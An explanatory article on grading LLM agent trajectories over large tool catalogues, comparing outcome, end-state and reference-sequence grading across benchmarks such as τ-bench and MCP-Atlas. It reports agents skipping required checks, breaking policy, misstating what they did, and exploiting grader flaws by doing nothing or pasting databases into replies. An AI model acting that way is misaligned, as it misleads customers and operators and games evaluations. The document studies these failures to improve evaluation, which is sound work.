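# Grading long agent trajectories over large tool catalogues

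## What is an agent trajectory, and what changes when hundreds of tools are available?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a database query or a payment, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. In a survey of the field, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast this with one-shot use, where a model answers a fixed prompt in a single pass. A common form of the loop is ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, which *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a cycle of thought, action and observation.

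The harness is the software around the model that offers it actions, carries them out and records the run. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Grading an agent is harder than grading a single answer because a run of forty actions can include a wrong one and still end with a reply that looks fine.

### Tools, calls and servers

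A tool is a function that the agent can ask the harness to run. For each tool, the model reads a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the tool `weather_current` requires a location and accepts an optional unit, which must be metric, imperial or kelvin. A tool call names the tool and gives its arguments, in this case San Francisco and imperial. The tool result is what the tool returns, here a line of text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies.

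The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these exchanges. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as those for using GitHub or a company's order database. The agent's application connects to each server, requests its list of tools and merges the lists into one registry. Nobody designs the merged registry as a whole. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The MCP specification recommends that the application add a prefix to tell them apart. A server may also change its list over time, so a test written in March can run against a different set of tools in June.

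### The record of a run

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives a compact definition:

τ = (g, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, a), with each step sᵢ = (hᵢ, cᵢ, oᵢ)

Here g is the user's goal and a is the final reply. Each step holds a thought h (the reasoning text the model writes before acting), a tool call c (a tool and its arguments) and an observation o (the result). Other papers define a trajectory differently. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the thoughts and keeps pairs of actions and results. *TrajAudit* (2026), a paper on coding agents, adds the state of the system between steps.

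The choice of what to record matters because a grader cannot find a fault that the record omits. For example, an agent might write a script that calls twenty tools in a row. The model then receives only the script's output, so a harness that logs only the model's conversation will miss the twenty calls.

The running example comes from Mohammadi's test environment. A customer-support agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. If the order is not eligible, it must escalate to a human. Suppose two runs handle the same €120 order, which qualifies for a full refund.

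| Step | Run that follows the procedure | Run that skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` → customer found | `get_customer` → customer found |
| 2 | `lookup_order` → €120, belongs to this customer | `lookup_order` → €120, belongs to this customer |
| 3 | `get_policy` → refund within 30 days, no fee | `get_policy` → refund within 30 days, no fee |
| 4 | `check_eligibility` → eligible, up to €120 | `issue_refund`, €120 → success |
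| 5 | `issue_refund`, €120 → success | `reply` → "We have refunded €120." |
| 6 | `reply` → "We have refunded €120." | |
| Records afterwards | order refunded, €120 | order refunded, €120 |

Nothing in the environment stops an agent from taking the shortcut. The refund tool checks that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded and that the amount does not exceed the total. Mohammadi deliberately left out an eligibility check, reasoning that a real payments interface would not have one either. The shortcut does no harm on this order, but on an order with a 10% restocking fee, an agent that refunds the full total without checking pays out €120 where the policy allows €108.

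### What a grader can read, and who can grade

The answer is the quickest thing to read because it includes only the request and the final reply, leaving out everything between them. The two refund runs have the same reply, so a grader that sees only the reply cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. The reply can also be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent reports a task as done but the records show otherwise.

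An end-state check catches that fault. This program compares the records the agent leaves with the records the task requires. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An outcome grade is based only on the answer or on the final state. Both refund runs earn a full outcome grade because each refunds the right amount for the order.

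They differ only in their steps, and a grade based on the steps is a process grade. The shortcut is an example of what *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls corrupt success, in which the agent reaches a correct end state by breaking the rules. In runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final database, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. GPT-5 also did the checking. The refund example is not an isolated case, although the range covers far more than skipped checks, since the violations also included ignored user preferences and misquoted policies.

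Programs, language models and people can all grade a trajectory using any of this evidence. A program can enforce a rule such as "no refund without a passing eligibility check earlier in the run". It can also compare the run with a reference trajectory, which is a sequence of calls prepared in advance that solves the task. According to Anthropic, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when an agent finds a valid route that their author did not foresee. A judge is a language model that reads some or all of the trajectory and gives a verdict. It copes better with open-ended behaviour, but its verdict on the same trajectory can vary, and its accuracy needs to be measured before anyone relies on it. Judges are measured against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

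Evaluators often combine them. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, one program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, another checks that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, paying and sending a confirmation, and a judge rates the tone and whether the explanation is based on the policy the agent fetched. The required calls don't include an eligibility check, so an agent that skipped one would still pass, because a process grade covers only the steps the evaluator chose to require.

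### From seven tools to hundreds

With seven tools, the harness can put every description in front of the model. Larger collections can fill the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once, measured in tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. At that rate of roughly 950 tokens per tool, about 210 tools would fill a 200,000-token window, and a little over 1,000 would fill a million-token window. Definitions also vary widely in length. Slack's 11 tools in this setup take about 21,000 tokens, nearly as many as GitHub's 35 tools.

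Tool descriptions take up space in the context, and models choose tools less accurately as the number of descriptions grows. Models also confuse tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

The usual remedy is a tool retriever, a search component that picks which tools to show. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* describes one version. The model starts with the search tool and perhaps a few tools in constant use. When it needs another tool, it writes a query as a text pattern or in ordinary words. The search covers the names and descriptions of all the tools and their arguments, and returns the three to five best matches. The system expands these into full definitions, and the model chooses one and calls it. The model then searches again, makes another call or answers. Tools it has found stay available for the rest of the conversation.

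This arrangement pulls apart three numbers that people often run together when they say that an agent "has 400 tools":

- The tool catalogue is all the tools that exist in the evaluation, whether or not the agent ever sees them. Anthropic's search accepts up to 10,000.
- The exposed tools are those whose descriptions the agent can read at a given step. With a retriever, this number starts small and grows during the run.
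- The tools the task needs are usually few. An exposed tool outside this group is a distractor.

Suppose the support desk becomes part of a company-wide catalogue of 400 tools, including `get_customer_invoices`, `lookup_shipment`, `check_warranty`, `issue_store_credit` and others similar to the ones the agent needs. The harness always shows `reply`. The agent searches four times (for customers, orders, policies and eligibility, and refunds), and each search returns four new tools. By the end, 17 tools are exposed, not counting the search tool. The refund needs six of them, and the other eleven are distractors. Repeating the experiment without a retriever exposes all 400 tools and raises the number of distractors from eleven to 394, which makes it a very different test even though the catalogue size is the same.

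None of these numbers gives the length of the run. In an example from Anthropic's post, an agent must find which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. This takes only three tools but more than twenty calls, because the agent must fetch each person's expenses separately.

Retrieval also makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. For example, a search for policies and eligibility might return `get_policy` and three distractors but miss `check_eligibility`, because its description uses other words. If the agent then refunds without checking eligibility, its calls look exactly like those of an agent that saw the tool and ignored it. The first failure comes from the retriever or the query, and the second from how the model handled the procedure. To tell them apart, a grader needs a record of which tools the agent could see at each step. A trajectory as defined above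 can include this record if the harness logs each search as a call and its matches as the observation.

### Why length matters

The four searches also lengthen the refund from six steps to ten, which gives the agent more chances to make an error. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, errors at different steps are independent, and nothing repairs an error. The chance of a flawless run of n steps is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% for six steps, 60% for ten, 28% for 25 and 8% for 50. To complete 90% of 25-step runs without an error, the agent would need to get each step right 99.6% of the time.

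People often quote this arithmetic. It is useful as a warning, but it is a poor forecast because real runs violate both assumptions.

Errors are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 1 will probably look up the wrong order at step 2 and refund it at step 5. Mohammadi, whose test runs each contain a single planted fault, notes that real runs "fail in cascades". For a given average accuracy, this clustering makes bad runs worse but leaves more runs free of errors. If nine of ten equally long runs are flawless and the tenth is wrong at half its steps, accuracy per step is still 95%, but 90% of the runs are clean, rather than the 28% expected if errors were independent.

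The results of Cao and colleagues show the same pattern across repeated attempts at a task. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If every attempt had an independent 79% chance of success, GPT-5 would have solved about 39% of the tasks in all four of four attempts (0.79⁴), but it solved 58%. Some tasks are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard, which an average success rate doesn't show.

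Agents also repair errors. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, applications should pass failures such as a wrongly formatted date back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. If an agent repairs half of its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises to 97.5%, and the share of 25-step runs that end without an unrepaired error rises from 28% to 53%. But the agent needs a sign that something went wrong, such as the error message that an invented product code produces. If it skips an eligibility check, the refund still succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to go back. Some actions, such as payments, are also hard to reverse.

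Many errors also do not affect the result. An agent that looks up the same order twice wastes a call but can still complete the task. For all these reasons, evaluators cannot calculate the success rate of whole runs from accuracy per step, or the reverse, so they have to measure both if they want both numbers.

A grader's errors also compound over a run. If a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly faulting each correct step, and one faulted step fails the run, it will reject 72% of flawless 25-step runs.

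### From API-Bank to MCP

Early benchmarks mainly tested whether a model could choose a tool and write a valid call. *API-Bank* (2023) had three levels of difficulty: calling a given tool, finding the tool first, and planning a series of finds and calls. Its evaluation set held 73 tools and 314 dialogues. *ToolLLM* (Qin et al., 2023) introduced ToolBench, which has a catalogue of more than 16,000 real web APIs. At that scale, *ToolLLM* used ChatGPT to judge whether a run had completed its instruction (the pass rate) and which of two runs was better (the win rate). ChatGPT agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on the first and 80.3% on the second. Some of the rules were lenient, so a run could pass if it tried the tools extensively but got nothing useful. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) regraded the published ToolBench runs with GPT-4o. The models ranked the same but scored much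 lower, probably because GPT-4o is a stricter grader than GPT-3.5. Many of the tools in those runs had also been failing.

Later benchmarks moved from judging single calls to judging whole tasks, a shift traced in surveys by Hu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. τ-bench (2024) compared databases instead of judging individual calls. MCP then made it practical to build tests on working software, and MCP-Universe followed in 2025. *ToolGate* (2026), which proposes a method for verifying tool calls, reports results on both ToolBench and MCP-Universe. It describes the MCP tasks as needing fewer calls but coming from more complex real systems. ToolBench is therefore still in use after three years, although the size of its catalogue no longer makes it stand out as a difficult test. Other work from 2026, such as TRAJECT-Bench, scores the trajectory directly.

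## Can a run be graded by its answer or end state alone?

Most agent benchmarks grade the outcome, with good reason. An agent that reaches the correct outcome gets the same score whichever route it takes, even if it looks up the order before the customer or retries a failed call twice. This matters more with a large catalogue, where overlapping tools create more valid routes. Outcome grades are also hard to dispute. Anyone can check whether the order record shows a refund of €120, but two experts may disagree about whether a second policy lookup was a mistake.

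To grade a run by its outcome alone, the evaluator must specify the correct outcome in advance, precisely enough for a program or a judge to compare the run with it. How hard this is depends on whether the task asks the agent to find information or to change something.

### Answers broken into claims

When a task asks only for information, the agent's reply is the only outcome. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, is a benchmark of 1,000 such tasks. The tasks run on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools in total. For each task, the agent gets 10 to 25 tools and needs to make three to six calls. All the tasks are read-only because the servers connect to live services whose state the runs must not change.

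In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The correct answer consists of five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie at 15%, their start dates and their localities. A judge reads the request and the agent's final answer, then scores each claim separately, giving 1 if the answer states it correctly, 0.5 if the answer gets it partly right, and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The run passes if the mean score, called coverage, is at least 0.75.

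GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched the wrong server for the campaigns, then told the user it couldn't find the data. Its claims scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a coverage of 0.40. GPT-5 covered all five claims. Suppose another agent finds the paper and the tie, gives two of the three start dates and omits the localities. Its claims score 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so its coverage is 3.5/5 = 0.70 and the run fails. With the third date, it would have reached 0.80 and passed, even without the localities.

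The effect of the 0.75 coverage threshold depends on how many claims a task has. On a five-claim task, coverage moves in steps of 0.1, so an agent needs 0.80 to pass. On a four-claim task, an agent can get one claim completely wrong and still pass. This scoring is generous for an answer that someone intends to act on, because a wrong claim loses no more credit than a missing one and the rubric deducts nothing for false statements that no claim covers.

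Bandi and colleagues repeated the scoring with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The order of the 13 models barely changed (the rank correlations were all 0.98 or higher), but the pass rates changed substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.4% at 0.65, 62.3% at the standard threshold and 53.8% at 0.85. The threshold therefore hardly affects comparisons between models, but a pass rate is a poor guide to how often the answers are good enough to use.

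They also compared the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three human annotators on a random sample of 100 tasks. The judge agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. They call this substantial, but it is lower than one might hope for single facts with known right answers, and an agreement rate does not show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. A judge that reads only the reply also can't tell whether the agent looked up a figure or guessed it correctly.

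The best score in the paper was 62.3%, and scores have risen since. On 25 October 2026, Scale's leaderboard had Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each score has a margin of about two points either way, so the true order could be different.

Part of the rise comes from changes in how the models were tested. In April 2026 Scale upgraded the judge, added retries for passing tool errors, replaced the limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls, and re-scored every model on the board. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54.1% to 70.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.3% to 69.8%, which turned Claude's eight-point lead into a virtual tie. o3-pro gained less than a point. Differences in model settings may explain some of this, but the pass threshold did not change. MCP-Atlas scores from 2025 and late 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

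### Comparing the records an agent leaves

Tasks that change something need an end-state check, and τ-bench set the pattern for such checks in 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and write a database. For each task, an annotator specifies the correct final state of the database. After the conversation, a program compares the actual database with that target, and the run fails if a required change is missing or an unwanted one was made. Some tasks also require certain text to appear in the agent's replies.

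This is simple because each τ-bench domain has one database. An agent that works across many applications leaves its results in different places and formats. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) therefore uses a separate verification script for every task in its benchmark, Toolathlon. The benchmark has 108 tasks spanning 32 applications and 604 tools, and a run takes about 20 turns on average. The paper reports that the best model in October 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 38.6% of the tasks.

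A script can test exactly what its task requires, but someone has to write and debug each one. Bandi and colleagues point out that the cost of hand-made tasks and verifiers has kept benchmarks of this kind below 250 tasks. With 108 tasks, sampling error alone gives Claude's score a margin of about nine points in either direction.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, use one formula for every task instead. Their benchmark has 315 tools, about half of which act on seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading app. The environment is one large nested dictionary, and the check compares three versions of it: before the run, as required, and after the run. It skips entries such as timestamps and random identifiers, which do not affect whether the result is correct. It then counts three things:

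- T, the entries that had to change
- M, the entries among these that end with the required value
- M_b, the entries that should have stayed the same but changed

The completion rate is R_c = M/T and the misbehaving rate is R_b = M_b/T. A run succeeds only if R_c = 1 and R_b = 0.

Suppose the refund customer has two orders and only the first qualifies for a refund. One agent refunds both orders. Another refunds the right order but wrongly deducts a 10% restocking fee.

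| Entry | Before | Required | Agent refunds both | Agent deducts a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, status | paid | refunded | refunded | refunded |
| Order 1, amount refunded | €0 | €120 | €120 | €108 |
| Order 2, status | paid | paid | refunded | paid |
| Order 2, amount refunded | €0 | €0 | €80 | €0 |
| Completion rate, R_c | | | 2/2 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Misbehaving rate, R_b | | | 2/2 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 |

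Both runs fail. The first agent did everything the task required but fails because it also took actions the task did not require. The second agent's wrong amount lowers its completion rate but does not count as misbehaviour, because the task required that entry to change.

Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models on ComplexMCP, with 55.3% of runs correct. Its completion rate was 85.8%, so it often failed after completing most of a task. Three volunteers who used the same tools from a command line succeeded 93.6% of the time. With only 47 tasks, Gemini's score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but it trails the volunteers by 38 points.

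A common mistake was to assume a clean starting state. In one example, the shopping cart already holds a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items the user wants without checking the cart, then buys everything in it, including the banana. Its reply could describe the purchase as a success, and every call would be valid, but comparing the states still catches the extra item.

However, an agent can have a low misbehaving rate because it does little, not because it is careful. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of any model, 1.4%, but succeeded on only 19.1% of tasks. It often gave up politely after an error, so it averaged fewer than three valid calls per task, compared with about ten for Gemini 3 Flash.

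Microsoft's ThinkingBox (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*) goes back to separate checks for each task, but on a larger scale. It has 507 tasks in five business settings, from online retail to IT support at a bank. The simulated user holds back some facts until the agent asks for them. Each task has yes-or-no checks on the final records and side effects, and a run must pass all of them. Thirty of the tasks also have checks on the final response, such as whether it includes a disclosure that the policy requires. Many of the failed runs ended normally after valid calls that had changed records, so a grader that looked only for error messages or malformed calls would have missed them.

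### One success or twenty in a row

A company that lets an agent issue refunds wants to know how consistently the agent gets the same kind of request right. τ-bench introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that k repeated runs of a task all succeed. If runs were independent and each had a 90% chance of success, the chance that 20 runs all succeed would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

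To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for k = 4 is 3,060/4,845, or 63%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fourth power gives 66%. This shortcut overestimates on average because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel out when the rate is raised to a power.

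When k equals n, a task counts as 1 if every run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 adds nothing to pass^20. Li, Ko and colleagues ran every ThinkingBox task 20 times with 18 models, and Claude Opus 5 led with a single-run success rate of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. It solved nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs and the rest about 36% of the time on average.

Kimi-K3's results show why pass^20 is worth reporting alongside the single-run score. Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% on single runs, nine points behind Opus 5, but only 17.6% on pass^20, 30 points behind. Its failures were spread over many more tasks than Opus 5's, so a user could rely on it for far fewer tasks.

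Many papers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.4% on pass@20 but only 10.9% on pass^20. Pass@k is useful where someone can test each attempt and discard the bad ones, as a programmer can with code. It is of little use for refunds, where every attempt moves money.

At k = 20 the measure is also very sensitive to faults in the test itself. If a checker wrongly fails 1% of good runs, or the simulated user derails 1% of them, a perfect agent would score about 82%, and no one could tell from the score that the test was at fault.

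### Runs that pass and should not

How much a skipped eligibility check matters to a benchmark depends on how often real agents take such shortcuts and what counts as a violation.

Cao and colleagues got their figure of 27% to 78% corrupt successes on τ-bench from a stricter score. They multiply the benchmark's own verdict, 1 or 0, by six more verdicts from a GPT-5 judge, so a single 0 fails the run. Four of the six cover integrity: whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it told the customer it had done, and reported data accurately. The other two cover whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every direct question.

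| Agent and domain | Success rate | After the six checks | pass^4 | pass^4 after the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

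In retail, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi, but the checks reverse their order. A company that chose by success rate alone would have picked the agent that more often misled its customers or broke the rules.

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it does not measure how many the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher.

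But the score treats all violations alike, even though some are much more serious than others. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline domain, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the others were false statements, such as citing a rule that does not exist or giving the wrong total for a refund. These matter to the customer, but comparing databases cannot detect them.

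A second study, *Willful Disobedience* (2026), reports an even higher rate, which needs more caution. It examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, that had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). But across all 140 Claude runs in the study, 449 of the 723 violations were of a single kind, in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. An operator might care about this, but it is much less serious than an unauthorised refund. Any figure for "successes that broke the rules" depends heavily on which rules the evaluator counts.

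An end-state check can cover the parts of a procedure that leave a record. In ThinkingBox's bank, an employee may need approval before getting access to an application. The checks compare the approval and ticket records as well as the access itself, so a skipped approval shows up as a missing record. The eligibility check in the refund example only reads data and doesn't change the end state, so only a log of the run can show whether it happened.

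*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of this blind spot by comparing τ-bench runs with successful reference runs and counting the differences in how many reading and writing actions each contained. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. For GPT-5, extra or missing reads had no statistically significant effect.

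They conclude that safeguards should concentrate on writes. The advice may be sound, but the evidence is partly circular because the benchmark defines success by the state of the database. An extra write is therefore close to a failure by definition, while a skipped read can lower the score only if it leads to a wrong write later.

An agent can even pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks are intentionally impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38% on the airline set, higher than a GPT-4o agent's 35%.

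An agent could pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by pasting the entire database into its replies, because the grader searched those replies for text from the database. τ-bench was typical, as seven of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had flaws in how they graded outcomes.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets three conditions for comparing states. The target must include every state that a successful run could produce. The comparison must cover records that should stay the same as well as those that should change. The target must also be complex enough that a trivial change cannot match it by chance.

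A task that calls for a refusal can never meet the third condition, because its target state is the same as its starting state. The evaluator therefore needs further evidence, such as a reply that gives the right reason or a log entry showing that the agent looked up the fare rules. Reporting the score of a do-nothing agent next to the real agents' scores would also help show how much of a score an agent can get without taking any action.

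ComplexMCP avoids the problem because its rates divide by the number of required changes. Every task must therefore require at least one change, and an idle agent scores zero. As a result, ComplexMCP cannot test whether an agent knows when to refuse.

### Wrong answer keys, and the repairs to τ-bench

End-state checks also fail runs that deserve to pass. Cuadron and colleagues audited τ-bench's answer keys and found some that break the benchmark's own policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails those tasks. In one retail task, the policy allows an exchange only for a different version of the product, but the key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one. In an airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, yet the key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate.

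Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults in their grading or wording. The faults include keys that contradict the policy, wrong passenger details, vague requests, and past dates that make the task impossible. Princeton now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks, where the top agent scores 83.1%. With so few tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

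Cao and colleagues found different faults when they read their runs. Some tasks left out legitimate alternatives, so one part of the grader accepted a route that the database comparison rejected. In other runs, the simulated user confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs passed by accident.

Faulty keys can also inflate the rate of corrupt success. When the key itself violates the policy, as with the $150 certificate, an agent can pass only by violating the policy too. This probably has little effect on Cao and colleagues' figures, since they traced only a few of their cases to faults in the benchmark.

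Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified, in December 2025. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, then adopted fixes from Amazon's audits and from other users, including Anthropic, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. The project's notes, in *tau2 bench*, list more than 75 task fixes, which removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected impossible constraints. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the release to March 2026 and says the maintainers now mark the original code as outdated. Scores on the old and new task sets are therefore not comparable, and older airline scores in particular deserve little weight.

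The same release added a harder banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it acts. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of these tasks, and about 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents. Sierra still grades the tasks by whether the correct updates reach the database, so an agent that makes those updates without reading the rules would pass.

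## How is a run compared with a reference sequence of tool calls?

Only the log of a run shows whether an agent read the rules before it acted. A program can grade that log by comparing the agent's calls with a reference trajectory. The comparison takes little compute and is repeatable, but the task may have solutions other than the reference.

### Five measures of a match

Let r be the reference, a list of m calls, and p the list of calls the agent made. R and P are the sets of distinct tools in r and p, and n() is the number of items in a set. Suppose the reference is A, B, C, D and the agent calls A, C, B, E, D.

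| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if p = r, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion (recall of required tools) | n(P ∩ R) / n(R) | 4/4 = 1 |
| Precision | n(P ∩ R) / n(P) | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Order agreement | length of LCS(p, r) / m | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Argument match | matched calls with correct arguments / matched calls | 3/4 = 0.75 if the agent fills in D wrongly |

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of tools that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is A, B, D (or A, C, D), so the extra call to E doesn't shorten it, but the swap of B and C does.

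Evaluators define argument match in several ways. Suppose the reference has four calls with two arguments each, and the agent gets one of call D's arguments wrong. If a call counts only when all its arguments are right, the score is 3/4. *Agent WARPP* (2025) counts single arguments instead, which would give 7/8. Retries complicate the comparison, because an agent may call D with a malformed date, read the error message and call it again correctly. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the agent's last attempt at each step with the reference. It also accepts any names for intermediate files, provided that the agent uses them consistently and the files exist.

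The choice of measure can change a score a great deal. Yu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on 53 spatial-analysis tasks with 117 tools. It scored 80% on the choice of tools (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 63% on order agreement and 40% on arguments. It scored 51% on the share of the reference it followed before its first deviation. That share would be 1/4 in the example above, since the agent deviates at its second call.

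"Exact match" can mean different things. In *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on tool planning, it requires the same tools in the same order. In TRAJECT-Bench, described below, it ignores order for tasks whose calls are independent, and compares only the tools' names. The "any-order match" in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* also allows extra calls, so the run A, C, B, E, D would pass if the arguments were right.

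Applied to the refund procedure from the first section, the measures give these results:

| Run | Exact match | Inclusion | Precision | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows it but looks up the order twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skips the eligibility check | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Refunds first, then checks eligibility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Exact match catches both violations, which an outcome grade would miss on an eligible order, but it also fails the run with the harmless second lookup. Order agreement passes that run and marks down the other two, but by the same amount as a run that omitted the reply, because every step counts equally. A company with a pass mark of 0.8 would accept an agent that pays first and checks afterwards.

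### How TRAJECT-Bench built its references

The largest published test of these measures on a big catalogue is *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026). *TRAJECT-Bench* uses 1,228 working tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. The tools fall into ten domains, ranging in size from email (70 tools) to finance (258). The paper reports a total of 5,670 queries, but its counts by domain add up to 5,870.

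In the parallel tasks, no call depends on the result of another. A language model received a type of task, such as finding accommodation, and the tools of that domain. It wrote a set of calls, usually between three and a little over ten, with all their arguments. A model then wrote two versions of the user's request. The direct version ("simple" in the paper) names what the user wants and gives the key arguments. The indirect version ("hard") hints at the same needs. For example, "hotels with good record" means sorting hotels by review score.

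In the sequential tasks, each call needs output from an earlier one. He and colleagues first drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could serve as the second's input. People then wrote chains along these arrows, such as from a city to a hotel's location to the hotel's details. A model filled in the particulars of each chain to make five detailed references, and wrote a request for each reference.

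The reference therefore came before the request. The builders ran the calls and checked that they worked, and inspectors confirmed that the request mentioned or implied every tool and argument. These checks show that the reference can serve the request, but not that it is the only sequence that can. This matters for the grade because other sequences may also work, especially if the request is loosely worded.

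One of the paper's examples fails to meet even the inspectors' rule. A user planning a trip wants hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports, and a list of cities for comparing the cost of living. The reference call is for reviews of hotel 700022612, a number that appears in neither version of the request. The call returned an error because it found no reviews, and the reference answer reports that error. An agent that found a real hotel with reviews would match neither the reference argument nor the reference answer.

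### Scores on direct and indirect requests

For the main results, the model saw all the tools in the request's domain and wrote its whole plan in one reply, with placeholders for results it did not yet have. This tests planning more than reacting to results. The scores date from 2025, when He, Dai and colleagues released the first version of the paper.

| Model and task | Exact match | Inclusion | Argument match | Answer accuracy |
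|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, direct parallel | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| Claude 4, indirect parallel | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.517 |
| Claude 4, sequential | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 mini, direct parallel | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5 mini, indirect parallel | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5 mini, sequential | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.692 | 0.677 |

Argument match can exceed inclusion because it covers only the required tools that the model chose. A call counts only if every argument matches the reference after a program normalizes details such as date formats and capitalization. A language model judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer.

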